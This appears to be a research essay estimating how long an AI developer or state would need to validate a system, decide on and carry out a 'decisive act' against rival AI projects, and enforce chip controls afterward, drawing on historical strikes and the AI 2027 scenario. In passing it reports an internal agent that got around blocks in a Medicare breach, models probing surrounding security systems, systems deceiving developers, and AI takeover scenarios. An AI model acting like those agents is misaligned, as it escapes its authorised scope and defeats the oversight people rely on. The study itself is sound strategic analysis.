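Only 21 days passed between the first atomic test and the bombing of Hiroshima because the Allies had made the main decisions earlier. Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. In the spring of 1945, a committee advising President Truman recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning. The United States was already at war with Japan and bombing its cities, and the bomber crews had been training for months. The order to use the bomb went out nine days after the test. A developer could match this speed only if it had settled nearly everything before its system was ready.

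The raid on bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, took much longer to approve. The White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (2011) gives the main dates. The CIA found the compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in August 2010, but officials didn't consider the intelligence good enough to plan an operation until mid-February 2011. President Obama chaired five meetings of the National Security Council from March 14 to April 28 and gave the order on April 29. The meetings spanned just over six weeks, and most of the nine months between finding the compound and ordering the raid went to working out who lived there.

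Whether bin Laden was at the compound remained uncertain until the raid. Time's *How It Went Down* counts 40 intelligence reviews between August and April. William McRaven, the admiral who commanded the raid, recalls in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that a late review still put the chance at 40% to 60%. The CIA's director had said that learning much more would take months. Faster analysis would have helped little, because the data didn't contain the missing facts. Leaders considering a decisive act might likewise be unable to find out whether a rival was one month or one year from a dangerous system.

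McRaven couldn't promise Obama that the plan would work until his team had rehearsed it, which took three weeks. The helicopters flew badly in hot air, so missing the first half of May would have meant waiting about four months, until September. According to the CIA's *Minutes and Years*, bin Laden planned to move house that September, but nobody in the American government knew this. If Obama had waited for better evidence, he might have lost his chance without knowing why. A developer's leaders run the same risk whenever they ask for another month of tests, since they don't know exactly when a rival will catch up.

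Osirak was a reactor that Iraq was building with French help, and Israel feared it would produce plutonium for a bomb. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012), Israel began tentative planning in 1978, and the cabinet approved a strike in October 1980. By then Israel had spent years trying to stop the project through diplomacy. Time's *Attack* reported that several ministers opposed the raid because they thought it would damage relations with the United States. The defence minister, who also opposed it, had resigned, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin had taken over the post.

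Two things made the decision more urgent. Israel had begun receiving fighters with enough range in July 1980, well ahead of schedule, because an American sale to Iran had fallen through. Israeli intelligence also expected the reactor to start operating between July and November 1981, after which bombing it would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Despite this deadline, Begin called off a strike planned for May when the opposition leader asked him to wait for the French election. The reactor still hadn't started by June, so the delay did no harm.

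Both governments saved time by not consulting their allies. The Obama administration told no other country about the compound. Israel's strike took the Reagan administration completely by surprise, according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel, and the United States suspended fighter deliveries but resumed them within three months. A country that attacked AI projects around the world could hardly expect to be forgiven so quickly, particularly by allies whose own projects it had stopped.

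### Why the nuclear monopoly went unused

The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical parallel to a lead that could support a decisive act. For four years, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually. It never attacked the Soviet programme. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced American planning. But striking first went against a powerful national ideal, so leaders who favoured it often said so only cryptically.

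The United States also had less power than the word "monopoly" suggests. It had few bombs and few means of delivering them, and the air force struggled to plan how to use them against the Soviet Union. Soviet armies could have responded by invading western Europe. American leaders also felt little urgency. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it. Above all, the United States would have had to start a war with a recent ally, whereas it was already fighting a war that Japan had started when it bombed Hiroshima.

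Supporters of a decisive act can reply that these obstacles might not apply to AI. An act that killed nobody would be easier to approve than a nuclear attack, and a sufficiently superior system might leave rivals unable to retaliate. Leaders who believed that a rival's AI would cause human extinction would also have a stronger motive than Truman did.

But the leaders would have to believe all this before the act, relying on what a company or an AI system told them. Barnett and Scher list turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge for a US national project, and they also ask how such a project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. A government that took those questions seriously might well let its lead run out, and that might be the right decision.

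### Authorising the act in advance

A leader could save time by approving the act before the system is ready, on the condition that certain things happen first. The order of July 25, 1945, for example, told the air force to drop the first atomic bomb once the weather allowed after about August 3, and to drop more as soon as they were ready. The second bomb fell on Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima, without a new decision by Truman, which saved time but gave Japan little time to respond to the first. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission.

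Obama left the timing of the bin Laden raid to McRaven, who postponed it by a day because of fog. McRaven had also decided beforehand that the helicopters would turn back if Pakistan detected them before the halfway point, and carry on if it detected them after three-quarters of the way. He lost one helicopter during the raid but had a spare ready.

McRaven could plan like this because he had led, joined or reviewed about 10,000 special operations and knew what tended to go wrong. Nobody has experience of decisive acts. A list of conditions written a year ahead could easily omit the one that mattered, or specify a test score that a system could reach without being safe. Once the conditions were met, staff might also find it harder to object than if they were deciding from scratch.

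Early approval also gives rivals more time to learn of the plan. Approval in principle doesn't guarantee speed. Israel, for example, struck more than seven months after its cabinet voted.

### Leaving the decision to AI

AI systems could draft intelligence assessments, legal opinions and military plans within hours, but people would still need time to read and question them. A developer could avoid that delay by letting the AI decide whether and when to act. Marsh thinks that handing control to superhuman AIs earlier might make a decisive strategic advantage much easier to build, but would probably end in an AI takeover.

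Delegating the decision to an AI system might not save time. The developer would have to trust the system's judgement about rivals, war and the future, which is closer to a full handoff than to a bounded task. If delegation saved two months of deliberation but added a year of validation, the developer would act ten months later. Skipping the extra validation would mean trusting an irreversible decision to a system whose judgement the developer hadn't checked.

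The Medicare breach shows that an agent can go wrong even on a routine task. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, but Albanese said it found a way around blocks. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model, and newer models have done better in some tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, while Astra never did. But its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, so good results from one model are weak evidence about its successor.

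Delegation would also remove people who might refuse. A chief executive may need the agreement of directors, lawyers and engineers, and a president may need officers to carry out an order. These people slow the decision down, but they could also stop a leader who wanted to use the system to seize power. Barnett and Scher associate that danger with a national project.

### How long to allow

These figures are judgements, and they exclude time spent only waiting for validation or equipment.

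| Decision-maker | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 week | 2 months | 8 months |
| Government | 10 days | 6 months | 2 years |

A company could decide in a week if its leaders had already agreed on the act and had tests ready, since OpenAI needed only a few days to conclude that Astra might be Critical. The middle case is 54 days, the sum of the 25 days OpenAI took to confirm this and the 29 days it took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. In the high case, the company spends two months on its own decision and then waits six months for a government to decide.

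For a government, the low case is close to the nine days between the first nuclear test and the order to use the bomb, and it requires as much advance agreement. The middle case falls between the ten weeks American officials spent planning and deliberating before the bin Laden raid and the nearly nine months the whole process took. Two years is roughly the time between Israel's first plans to attack Osirak and the cabinet's approval.

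All of these cases except the nuclear monopoly ended in a decision to go ahead, so the ranges based on them probably make approval look faster and more certain than it would be. A company's board or a head of government could refuse, or keep asking for more evidence until a rival caught up.

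## Keeping rivals stopped afterwards

Rivals can start rebuilding the day after a decisive act, but the developer needs them to stay stopped until the rest of its plan is complete, which could take years. Some of the arrangements for this must be in place before the developer's lead runs out, while others can follow later.

### Setbacks and lasting denial

A one-off setback delays a rival for a limited time. Once the rival has repaired the damage, as the victims of past cyberattacks did, it can resume development, and it will expect another attack.

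Lasting denial prevents the rival from resuming development even after it has had time to recover. Somebody has to control the supply of chips, find hidden projects and respond when a country breaks the rules, with enough political support to keep doing so for years. A weakness in one of these can make the others useless. For example, finding a hidden project doesn't help if nobody is willing to stop it.

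How much enforcement the developer needs depends on whether its rivals still have chips and the industry to make them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that would halt the development of more capable AI but let countries keep their chips. They admit that a country that ignored it might then build superintelligence quickly. If the world had instead dismantled its chips and the industry that makes them, they think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure.

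An act that removed both the chips and the means of making them might keep rivals stopped for years with little enforcement. But it would also deprive allies and ordinary businesses of chips, so other countries would find it very hard to accept. Any hidden chips that survived would also be more valuable, because almost nobody else would have any.

### What enforcement takes when countries agree

In *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China monitor each other's chips under an arrangement called Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* explains that they start by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, which should be fairly easy because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check.

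The two governments then find nearly all existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each side can inspect the other's. Monitoring equipment shows both governments what the chips are doing. That equipment doesn't exist yet, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates it would take one to two years to prepare.

Scher and colleagues describe the institutions such a system would need. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy, and each member would have a veto. A technical body under it would track chips, check how their owners use them and police research. The technical body could tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

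The draft agreement bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. It also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the training limit. The table gives the draft's main estimates of how long the work would take.

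| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Find the large data centres | days or weeks |
| List all clusters above the limit and move them to declared sites | 120 days |
| Develop secure monitoring built into the chips | 2 to 5 years |
| Fit it to existing chips that governments already track | a further 1 to 2 years |

Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses. The 120 days could also be too short if the declared sites lacked room for the chips and more space had to be built.

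Monitoring can begin before the technology to build it into chips is ready, because the first months don't depend on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Built-in monitoring would later let owners use chips for more purposes with fewer inspections.

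The 120 days start only when the treaty enters into force, and negotiating a treaty can take far longer than any AI lead. The START treaty, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation and entered into force three years after its signing. Governments that had just seen a decisive act might move faster, or they might refuse to negotiate with the country responsible.

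Some preparation could happen before the act. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research done now could make later agreements cheaper to verify and ease governments' security concerns. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. But a developer planning a secret act probably could not ask its rivals to help design the inspections that would follow.

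### What changes without consent

In the draft agreement, each government helps find the chips in its own country. It can search sales records, question technicians, send the police and require owners to report their chips. A government that hadn't agreed to the controls would probably use the same powers to hide its chips. The enforcer would have to rely on satellites, spies and suppliers abroad, and could easily miss the smaller data centres.

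American export controls show that many chips can get past rules the other country doesn't accept. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch's central estimate assumes that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of it. Selling the smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers can advertise them.

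The 3% is twice the 1.5% that Plan A's inspectors would miss, but the figures aren't strictly comparable. Some smuggled chips may sit in data centres that satellites can see. A country that had just carried out a decisive act would also probably enforce its rules much harder than the United States has enforced its export controls, though the rival government would be trying much harder to evade those rules.

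Responding to violations is also harder without the rival's consent. Members of the draft treaty agree in advance on measures that start with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a project directly. If the rival has agreed to nothing, each serious response is another hostile act, with its own risk of war. The developer's leaders and their successors would have to keep approving such responses.

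Even agreements that countries enter willingly can collapse. According to *Introducing Plan A*, START and its successor lasted a few decades, but the 2015 Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project expects China to accept Plan A partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. A decisive act would instead leave China permanently in second place. The leader could make its terms more acceptable by placing equal limits on itself, but it would then give up much of the advantage it had just used.

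Enforcement also has to reach beyond the nearest rival. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### How the protection wears off

As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. A hidden group of chips that is harmless today can therefore become dangerous without growing.

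Suppose that on the day of the act, a dangerous system takes one million H100s a year to train, and that this requirement halves every year. A hidden stock of H chips becomes large enough after

log₂(1,000,000 / H) years

The table applies this to several sizes of hidden stock. The second column summarises Scher and colleagues' view of how hard each size is to find. The last column assumes that the requirement falls threefold each year, the historical rate they cite.

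| Hidden H100s | Difficulty of finding them | Large enough after, if the requirement halves yearly | Large enough after, if it falls threefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | easy | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 10,000 | probably fairly easy | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 | unclear | 10.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 100 | possibly quite difficult | 13.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 16 | allowed without monitoring | 15.9 years | 10.1 years |

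The training run then takes another year. With 10,000 chips and a requirement that halves yearly, the hidden project would have its dangerous system after 7.6 years.

Even if inspectors find nine-tenths of a hidden stock of 10,000 chips, they delay the rival by only 3.3 more years. The rival can shorten the delay by a year if it doubles its hidden stock or replaces its chips with ones that are twice as fast. If a rival could gather 660,000 smuggled chips into one project, it would have enough computing power after seven months.

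The enforcer would also have to find ever smaller clusters. If the computing power needed for dangerous AI fell threefold each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and below one after three to give the same protection. Eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues don't think governments should monitor those.

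Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would shorten every figure in the halving column by nearly three years, possibly with little warning.

The example may be too pessimistic about stopping hidden projects, because it assumes they get every new algorithm. One reader in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, a small project might be unable to discover or use many improvements. The leader's AI could also become better at finding hidden projects. The starting requirement of a million chips is also invented, and a requirement ten times larger would add 3.3 years to each figure in the halving column.

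The draft agreement would ban research that makes AI more capable, in order to slow the erosion. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Plan A also restricts algorithmic progress but allows computing power to grow, since ideas spread to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Critics worry that if the agreement collapsed, countries could quickly use the extra chips for dangerous work. One commenter would instead restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and guesses that this alone would often provide 15 to 30 years.

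Keeping discoveries secret wouldn't fully solve the problem. One participant in the discussion wanted American and Chinese officials to watch each other's laboratories and stop researchers from publishing breakthroughs. Another replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

### Pressure inside the winning project

Even if every rival stays stopped, the winners may not use the time they have gained. One writer on alignment illustrates this with a scenario deliberately favourable to them. People who are making themselves more intelligent build a limited AI, which copies them into software and permanently removes every outside threat. They also have a plan for a much more powerful AI that would act on its own authority, and intend to study the plan at length before launching that AI.

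Then the newest and most capable members realise that the latest enhancement has changed their values. The others could remove them from power as soon as they found out, so the newest members have a reason to persuade everyone to launch quickly, before anyone has properly checked the plan.

The same thing could happen without any enhancement. If a launch needs a two-thirds vote and the majority in favour is shrinking each year, its members have a reason to launch while they still have the votes. The writer adds that people who are good at building a system aren't necessarily good at noticing that its goal is bad. In the writer's example, a prominent proposal for combining everyone's wishes would have given extra influence to people who wanted to hurt others, and nobody noticed for years.

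A commenter objected that an act isn't pivotal unless it buys ample time. The writer replied that Arbital counts copying fifty researchers as pivotal, even though they might still fail to solve alignment. An act can therefore be pivotal because it greatly improves the odds of success, whether or not it buys a long time.

The reply settles how to use the word, but not how much time the winners would have. The first scenario is contrived, but a president nearing the end of a term or a chief executive losing the board's support could feel similar pressure. Hidden projects could add to that pressure. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might eventually have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The useful time is therefore the shorter of how long rivals stay stopped and how long the winners are willing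 to wait.

### Which set-up time counts towards the lead

The time needed to set up a control counts towards the required lead if a rival could build a dangerous system before the control was ready. The developer has to gain control of the largest data centres and the supply of new chips before its lead runs out, and it must be able to respond to violations. It can spend longer looking for small clusters, because in the example 1,000 hidden chips wouldn't be enough to build a dangerous system until six to ten years had passed. Built-in monitoring, research limits and agreements with countries that are far behind can also wait.

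This changes if a rival already has a dangerous system, perhaps one it stole from the developer. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control how AI systems are run as well as how they are trained. Running a system usually takes far fewer chips than training it, so small clusters could matter from the first day.

The delay that an act causes rivals can cover part of the time needed to set up controls on them. Suppose the act delays every rival by 42 days and the controls take 120 days to set up. The remaining 78 days have to come out of the lead, which would use up nearly all of an 84-day lead even if the earlier stages had taken no time.

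The values below are judgements. They run from the end of the act until the essential controls work, and they exclude negotiations.

| Rivals' attitude | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| They consent | 2 weeks | 4 months | 2 years |
| They don't consent | none | 8 months | never complete |

The low case is two weeks, which is enough time to find the largest data centres and send inspectors, given consent. The middle case is the 120 days in the draft agreement. In the high case, neither side admits inspectors until Plan A's monitoring equipment is ready.

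Without consent, the low case assumes that the act has disabled the large data centres and stopped the supply of new chips, and that the developer can do the same again immediately. The middle case is double the 120 days because nobody would give the developer a list of chips. In the high case, the rival hides or replaces its chips faster than the developer can find them.

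## Adding up the stages and comparing the total with the lead

Every stage of a decisive act now has a low, a middle and a high duration. Adding these across the stages gives a low, a middle and a high estimate of the required lead, which can be compared with the leads AI developers have had. The durations are judgements, some based on a single historical case, so the totals show what those judgements imply and don't predict how long an act would take.

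### Three acts and their totals

The total depends heavily on how the actor would stop its rivals, so the table separates three acts. In the software act, a state disrupts its rivals' computers and relies on its existing armed forces to deter retaliation. In the industrial act, a state first builds new robots or weapons in large numbers. In the new-technology act, a company whose system has just gone through a very fast takeoff develops molecular nanotechnology and decides on its own to use it.

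Each duration appears as low / middle / high. All three acts assume that rivals don't consent to the controls that follow.

| | Software act (state) | Industrial act (state) | New-technology act (company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating the system | 6 weeks / 6 months / 10 years | 6 weeks / 6 months / 10 years | 6 weeks / 6 months / 10 years |
| Preparing the means | 1 week / 3 months / 2.5 years | 6 months / 20 months / 5 years | 1 month / 5 years / several decades |
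| Deciding | 10 days / 6 months / 2 years | 10 days / 6 months / 2 years | 1 week / 2 months / 8 months |
| Setting up controls | none / 8 months / never complete | none / 8 months / never complete | none / 8 months / never complete |
| Consecutive steps | final order, act, controls | final order, act, controls | final order, act, controls |
| Steps that can overlap | validation, preparation, deliberation | validation, factory work, deliberation | validation, experiments, deliberation |
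| Work that could start early | tests, planning by people, approval in principle | tests, factory, parts, approval in principle | tests, general-purpose laboratories |
| **Total without overlap** | 8 weeks / 23 months / never complete | 8 months / 40 months / never complete | 11 weeks / 76 months / never complete |
| **Total with full overlap** | 6 weeks / 14 months / never complete | 6 months / 28 months / never complete | 6 weeks / 68 months / never complete |

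The middle total for the software act assumes six months each for validation and deliberation, and three for preparation. If all three run at the same time, the state can act at the end of month 6, and the controls are ready at the end of month 14. If they run one after another, the controls aren't ready until month 23.

The totals leave out how long the physical acts would take, because no past operation is similar enough to base an estimate on. This makes the industrial and new-technology acts look slightly quicker than they would be. A software operation would add a few days to the totals that assume full overlap, since the state can't launch it until validation is over.

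Full overlap is also a generous assumption because the developer would have to let an unvalidated system prepare an intrusion, design robots or plan experiments, and leaders would have to give the order as soon as the test results arrived. A cautious developer would fall between the two totals.

The high totals are all open-ended, because rivals might hide or replace chips faster than anyone could find them. Leaving the controls out of the sum would hardly help, since validation alone takes ten years in the high case and nanotechnology might take several decades.

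An early start makes the most difference to the industrial act. In the worked example of an American car plant, a developer that had already converted the plant would need 11.5 months to make its robots, and the middle total with overlap would fall from 28 months to 19.5. If the plant was already making a suitable robot at full capacity, the robots would take 4.5 months. Validation and deliberation would then be the longest stages before the act, and the total would fall to 14 months, the same as for the software act.

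Some necessary work isn't in the table because it has to start well before the system is ready. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that quick fixes over a few months could keep a determined state out of an AI company. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that American data centres depend on Chinese components, many of which could be used for surveillance or sabotage, and that moving their production to the United States would take years. A developer that began this work only when its system was ready would lose its lead before finishing.

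### Comparison with four leads

Seven weeks is about how long a model has typically led Epoch's index. Four months is a little longer than the recent median lead between companies, and one year is close to GPT-4's lead, the longest in the series. No developer has had a lead of three years. In Greenblatt's plans for reducing the risk of misaligned AI, the US government secures one to three years for safety work, while a leading company without such help has two to nine months.

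The next table shows which totals would fit within each lead.

| Lead | Software act | Industrial act | New-technology act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | low, with full overlap only | none | low, with full overlap only |
| 4 months | low | none | low |
| 1 year | low | low | low |
| 3 years | low and middle | low, and middle with full overlap | low |

With a lead of a year or less, the developer has time for any of the acts only if its stages add up to the low total. For that to happen, the tests must find nothing unexpected, the leaders must have already agreed, and the act must damage rivals so badly that the developer needs no time to set up controls. The new-technology act also needs an early breakthrough.

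On its middle values, the software act needs 14 months, which is the closest any of the acts comes to fitting within a year. Its operation delays the rival by six weeks, which extends a 12-month lead to 13.5 months, still two weeks too short. If rivals accepted controls after the operation, setting them up would take four months instead of eight and the total would fall to ten months, but a state can't plan on rivals agreeing to controls just after it has disabled their computers.

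Rivals could discover the preparations long before a three-year lead ended. On the middle values, they discover them after three months and respond six months later, in month 9. With full overlap, the state carries out the software act in month 6, so when rivals respond, the state has completed only three of the eight months of work on controls. The industrial act isn't ready until month 20, 11 months after the response.

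### Why adding best guesses misleads

Suppose a plan has five stages: validation, preparation, decision, act and controls. Each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, and a delay in one makes a delay in another no more or less likely. The chance that all five finish on time is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The plan would have at least one delay two-thirds of the time, even though each stage would probably finish on time. For an 80% chance of no delays, each stage would need about a 96% chance of finishing on time.

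The size of the delays matters too. If each of five stages usually takes two months but has a one in five chance of taking twelve, the most likely durations add up to ten months. One late stage raises the total to 20 months, and two raise it to 30. There is a 67% chance that the plan takes at least 20 months and a 26% chance that it takes at least 30. A planner who added up the most likely durations would therefore expect to finish within a year, but the plan would usually take longer.

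The real ranges are lopsided in the same way. Validation can take at most four and a half months less than its middle value, but up to nine and a half years more. Early finishes in other stages can make up for a small delay but not one of several years.

Overlapping stages reduces the total time, but one late stage can still delay the act. If the act has to wait for both validation and preparation, and each has an 80% chance of being ready, the chance that both are ready is only 64%. A late stage causes no delay if it has time to spare, as preparation does in the middle case of the software act.

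*We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about a safety plan that Google published in April 2025, listing eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, the plan would have a 17% chance of working. The post argues for plans that offer several ways to meet a condition. In the five-stage example, having two independent ways to prepare the means, each 80% likely to be ready, would raise that stage's chance to 96%. The chance of finishing everything on time would rise from 33% to only 39%, because the other four stages would still have no alternative.

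### Shared causes of delay and speed

The stages of a real plan wouldn't be independent. If a test showed that the system was deceiving its developer, validation would take longer, engineers would have to recheck the system's designs, and leaders would hesitate to approve the act. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* similarly notes that a company's decisions to pause and to hand over to AI depend strongly on how its safety work is going. Sabotaged components in a data centre could both slow the tests and reveal the preparations.

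Shared causes make it more likely that all the stages finish on time, because the delays fall together instead of occurring in different attempts. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a problem that delays all five stages. To keep each stage's overall chance at 80%, each must have an 89% chance when that problem doesn't occur. The chance that everything finishes on time is then

0.9 × 0.89⁵ = 0.50

If every delay had the same cause, the figure would be 80%, but the failures would be worse because all five stages would be late at once.

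Trade-offs between stages, by contrast, make it less likely that every stage finishes on time. If a developer shortens validation, its leaders may take longer to approve the act because they have less evidence. If validation and the decision were each late 20% of the time but never in the same attempt, both would be on time in 60% of attempts, compared with 64% if the delays were independent.

A shared cause can also speed up every stage, which is the best argument for taking the low totals seriously. If each of five stages had an independent 10% chance of reaching its low value, the chance of all five doing so would be 1 in 100,000. But a system far more capable than expected might shorten the tests, the design work and the preparation together. If there were a 5% chance of such a system and it brought every stage down to its low value, the low total would have a chance of about 5%, which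 is too high for rivals to ignore even though the developer couldn't count on it.

The same advance could also help the rival, though, and so shorten the lead.

### What a four-month lead would require

With the middle values, a four-month lead is too short because validation alone takes six months. Faster factories or experiments wouldn't change that. A more useful calculation is to set every stage except the longest to its low value, then work out how long the longest could take without the total exceeding the lead.

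For the industrial act without overlap, the sum is

4 months − 6 weeks − 10 days = about 10 weeks

This leaves 10 weeks for production, which takes 20 months in the middle case. The table does the same sum for each act.

| Act | Longest stage, middle value | Limit without overlap | Limit with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | controls, 8 months | 9 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Industrial | production, 20 months | 10 weeks | 4 months |
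| New technology | development, 5 years | 10 weeks | 4 months |

The software act would need controls in place within at most about a third of the time the middle value allows. Delaying the rival by six weeks would extend the limit with full overlap from 11 weeks to about four months. That would be just enough for the 120 days in MIRI's draft treaty, but that figure assumes that governments help inspectors find the chips.

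For the industrial act, production would have to be at least five times faster. Even a converted plant already making 22,500 suitable robots a month would make only 90,000 in four months, or about 52,000 in ten weeks, which is short of the 100,000 needed. A state could therefore save more time by needing fewer robots than by finding a slightly faster way to make them.

The new-technology act would need development to be 15 times faster with full overlap and about 25 times faster without it. If each experiment took a week and had to wait for the previous one's result, the company could do 17 experiments in four months or ten in ten weeks.

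### The timings in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through a fast takeoff. Its dates are forecasts and guesses, but the scenario puts validation, production and controls on one timeline.

In the first half of "AI 2027", OpenBrain goes from a superhuman programmer in March 2027 to close to superintelligence that autumn. Its competitors start three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think AI could plausibly advance up to five times faster or slower than they describe, so the progress they expect in one year might take between about ten weeks and five years.

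By October 2027, OpenBrain's researchers suspect that their newest system is working against them, and DeepCent is two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings, and the table covers the one in which OpenBrain slows down.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | An oversight committee votes to slow down and reassess |
| November 2027 | The US government shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain |
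| December 2027 | DeepCent has caught up |
| January 2028 | OpenBrain has an aligned system |
| February 2028 | The president decides to defeat China outright, and OpenBrain starts converting car factories |
| April 2028 | OpenBrain has superintelligence |
| May 2028 | The new robot factories are running |
| July 2028 | The United States and China agree a treaty |
| October 2028 | Chips that can run only approved AI systems are still a minority |

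Alignment takes about three months in this ending, half the middle value for validation but still longer than OpenBrain's lead. Kokotajlo says in the interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he now thinks three months would be too short. Even in the scenario, some researchers beg for more time in April because AI systems wrote most of the tests indicating that the superintelligence is safe.

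Production is much faster than in the car-plant example. The factories are running three months after conversion starts, and the scenario projects output of a million robots and other machines a month by the middle of 2028. It assumes that nearly a million superintelligences direct the work, talking to every supplier and instructing workers through their phones, and that this makes conversion about five times faster than in the Second World War. A fivefold speed-up would cut the 20-month robot project to four months.

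Little evidence supports that assumption. Its authors cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, but they treat the remark very sceptically. They also call their own figure very uncertain. They don't claim that superintelligence removes the physical delay, and in their account buying and assembling equipment is still what slows the robots down.

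The timeline also gives an estimate of what a state could do with software alone. In early 2027, American cyberattacks fail to do serious damage because DeepCent has cut its systems off from outside networks. Attacks and the precautions against them slow the company by 25% in December and 40% by February 2028. With a 40% slowdown, work that would have taken DeepCent four months takes 6.7. This would usefully extend a lead, but the attacks would have to continue, and DeepCent would still finish the work.

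OpenBrain's side completely stops only its American rivals. This takes roughly a month and relies on the law and the consent of the companies' leaders, who get places in the merged project. The scenario never shows how long a decisive act against China would take. In February the president chooses to win outright, but five months later his government makes a deal with a rival whose AI is also superhuman. Both governments then agree to the chip replacement, so its timing doesn't show how long controls would take without that agreement. China considers going to war but doesn't. The scenario also leaves out most of the legal and military planning.

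In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and nearly skips validation. It makes some quick fixes, which don't work, and its AI reaches superintelligence in December 2027. China has a superhuman system of its own by early 2028. Robot production reaches a million a month only at the end of 2028, and the United States and China make a deal in 2029. The AIs kill almost everyone in mid-2030, two and a half years after superintelligence. They could have acted sooner, but the scenario has them wait until success is nearly certain.

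*AI 2040*, also by the AI Futures Project, gives a timeline for a pivotal process rather than a decisive act. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a plan to slow research, make laboratories more open and spread power among more companies and countries. The plan's ten-year delay is time for society to prepare, so it can't be compared with the months one developer would need to stop the others.

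### The bottleneck in each act

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. A fast takeoff would show that developers had overcome the bottlenecks to AI progress, but they could still face bottlenecks to using the AI, which differ between the three acts.

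A state could carry out the software act with computers and forces it already had, so sceptics are wrong to treat construction as the bottleneck. But even if preparation were instantaneous, the middle total with overlap would be 14 months. That time goes on validation, deliberation and controls, which all depend on people the developer can't easily hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that many social processes, such as passing laws, can't be sped up arbitrarily. To finish within four months, a state would have to come close to the low value for all three.

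The sceptics' argument is strongest for the industrial act. Even if validation and deliberation were instantaneous, the middle total with full overlap would still be 28 months, because the developer would have to wait for its factories. Superintelligent management could weaken the argument by speeding up production. If production took four months, as *AI 2027*'s speed-up implies, the total would drop to 14 months, and the state would face the same delays as in the software act. Having the right factory beforehand would shorten the total by nearly as much, and a state could arrange that regardless of what superintelligence can do.

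For the new-technology act, development is the bottleneck if the company needs a few hundred experiments in sequence, as the middle value assumes. If it needs only a handful, validation becomes the bottleneck, because the machines could be ready in a month, before even the shortest validation would end. The company would then have to decide whether to trust self-copying machines designed by a system it had tested for less than six weeks.

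## Spending the lead on safety or on the act

If the same people and computers have to make a developer's system safe and prepare to stop its rivals, the developer must divide its lead between the two jobs. On the middle values, validation takes six months and even the quickest of the three acts takes 14, so a developer with a lead of less than a year doesn't have time for both. It might do better to spend the time on safety alone or on negotiating with its rivals. It could even let a rival overtake it and give that rival the results of its safety work.

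### Plans for different amounts of time

Greenblatt sorts his plans for reducing the risk of misaligned AI by how much political will there is, because that determines how much time safety researchers get.

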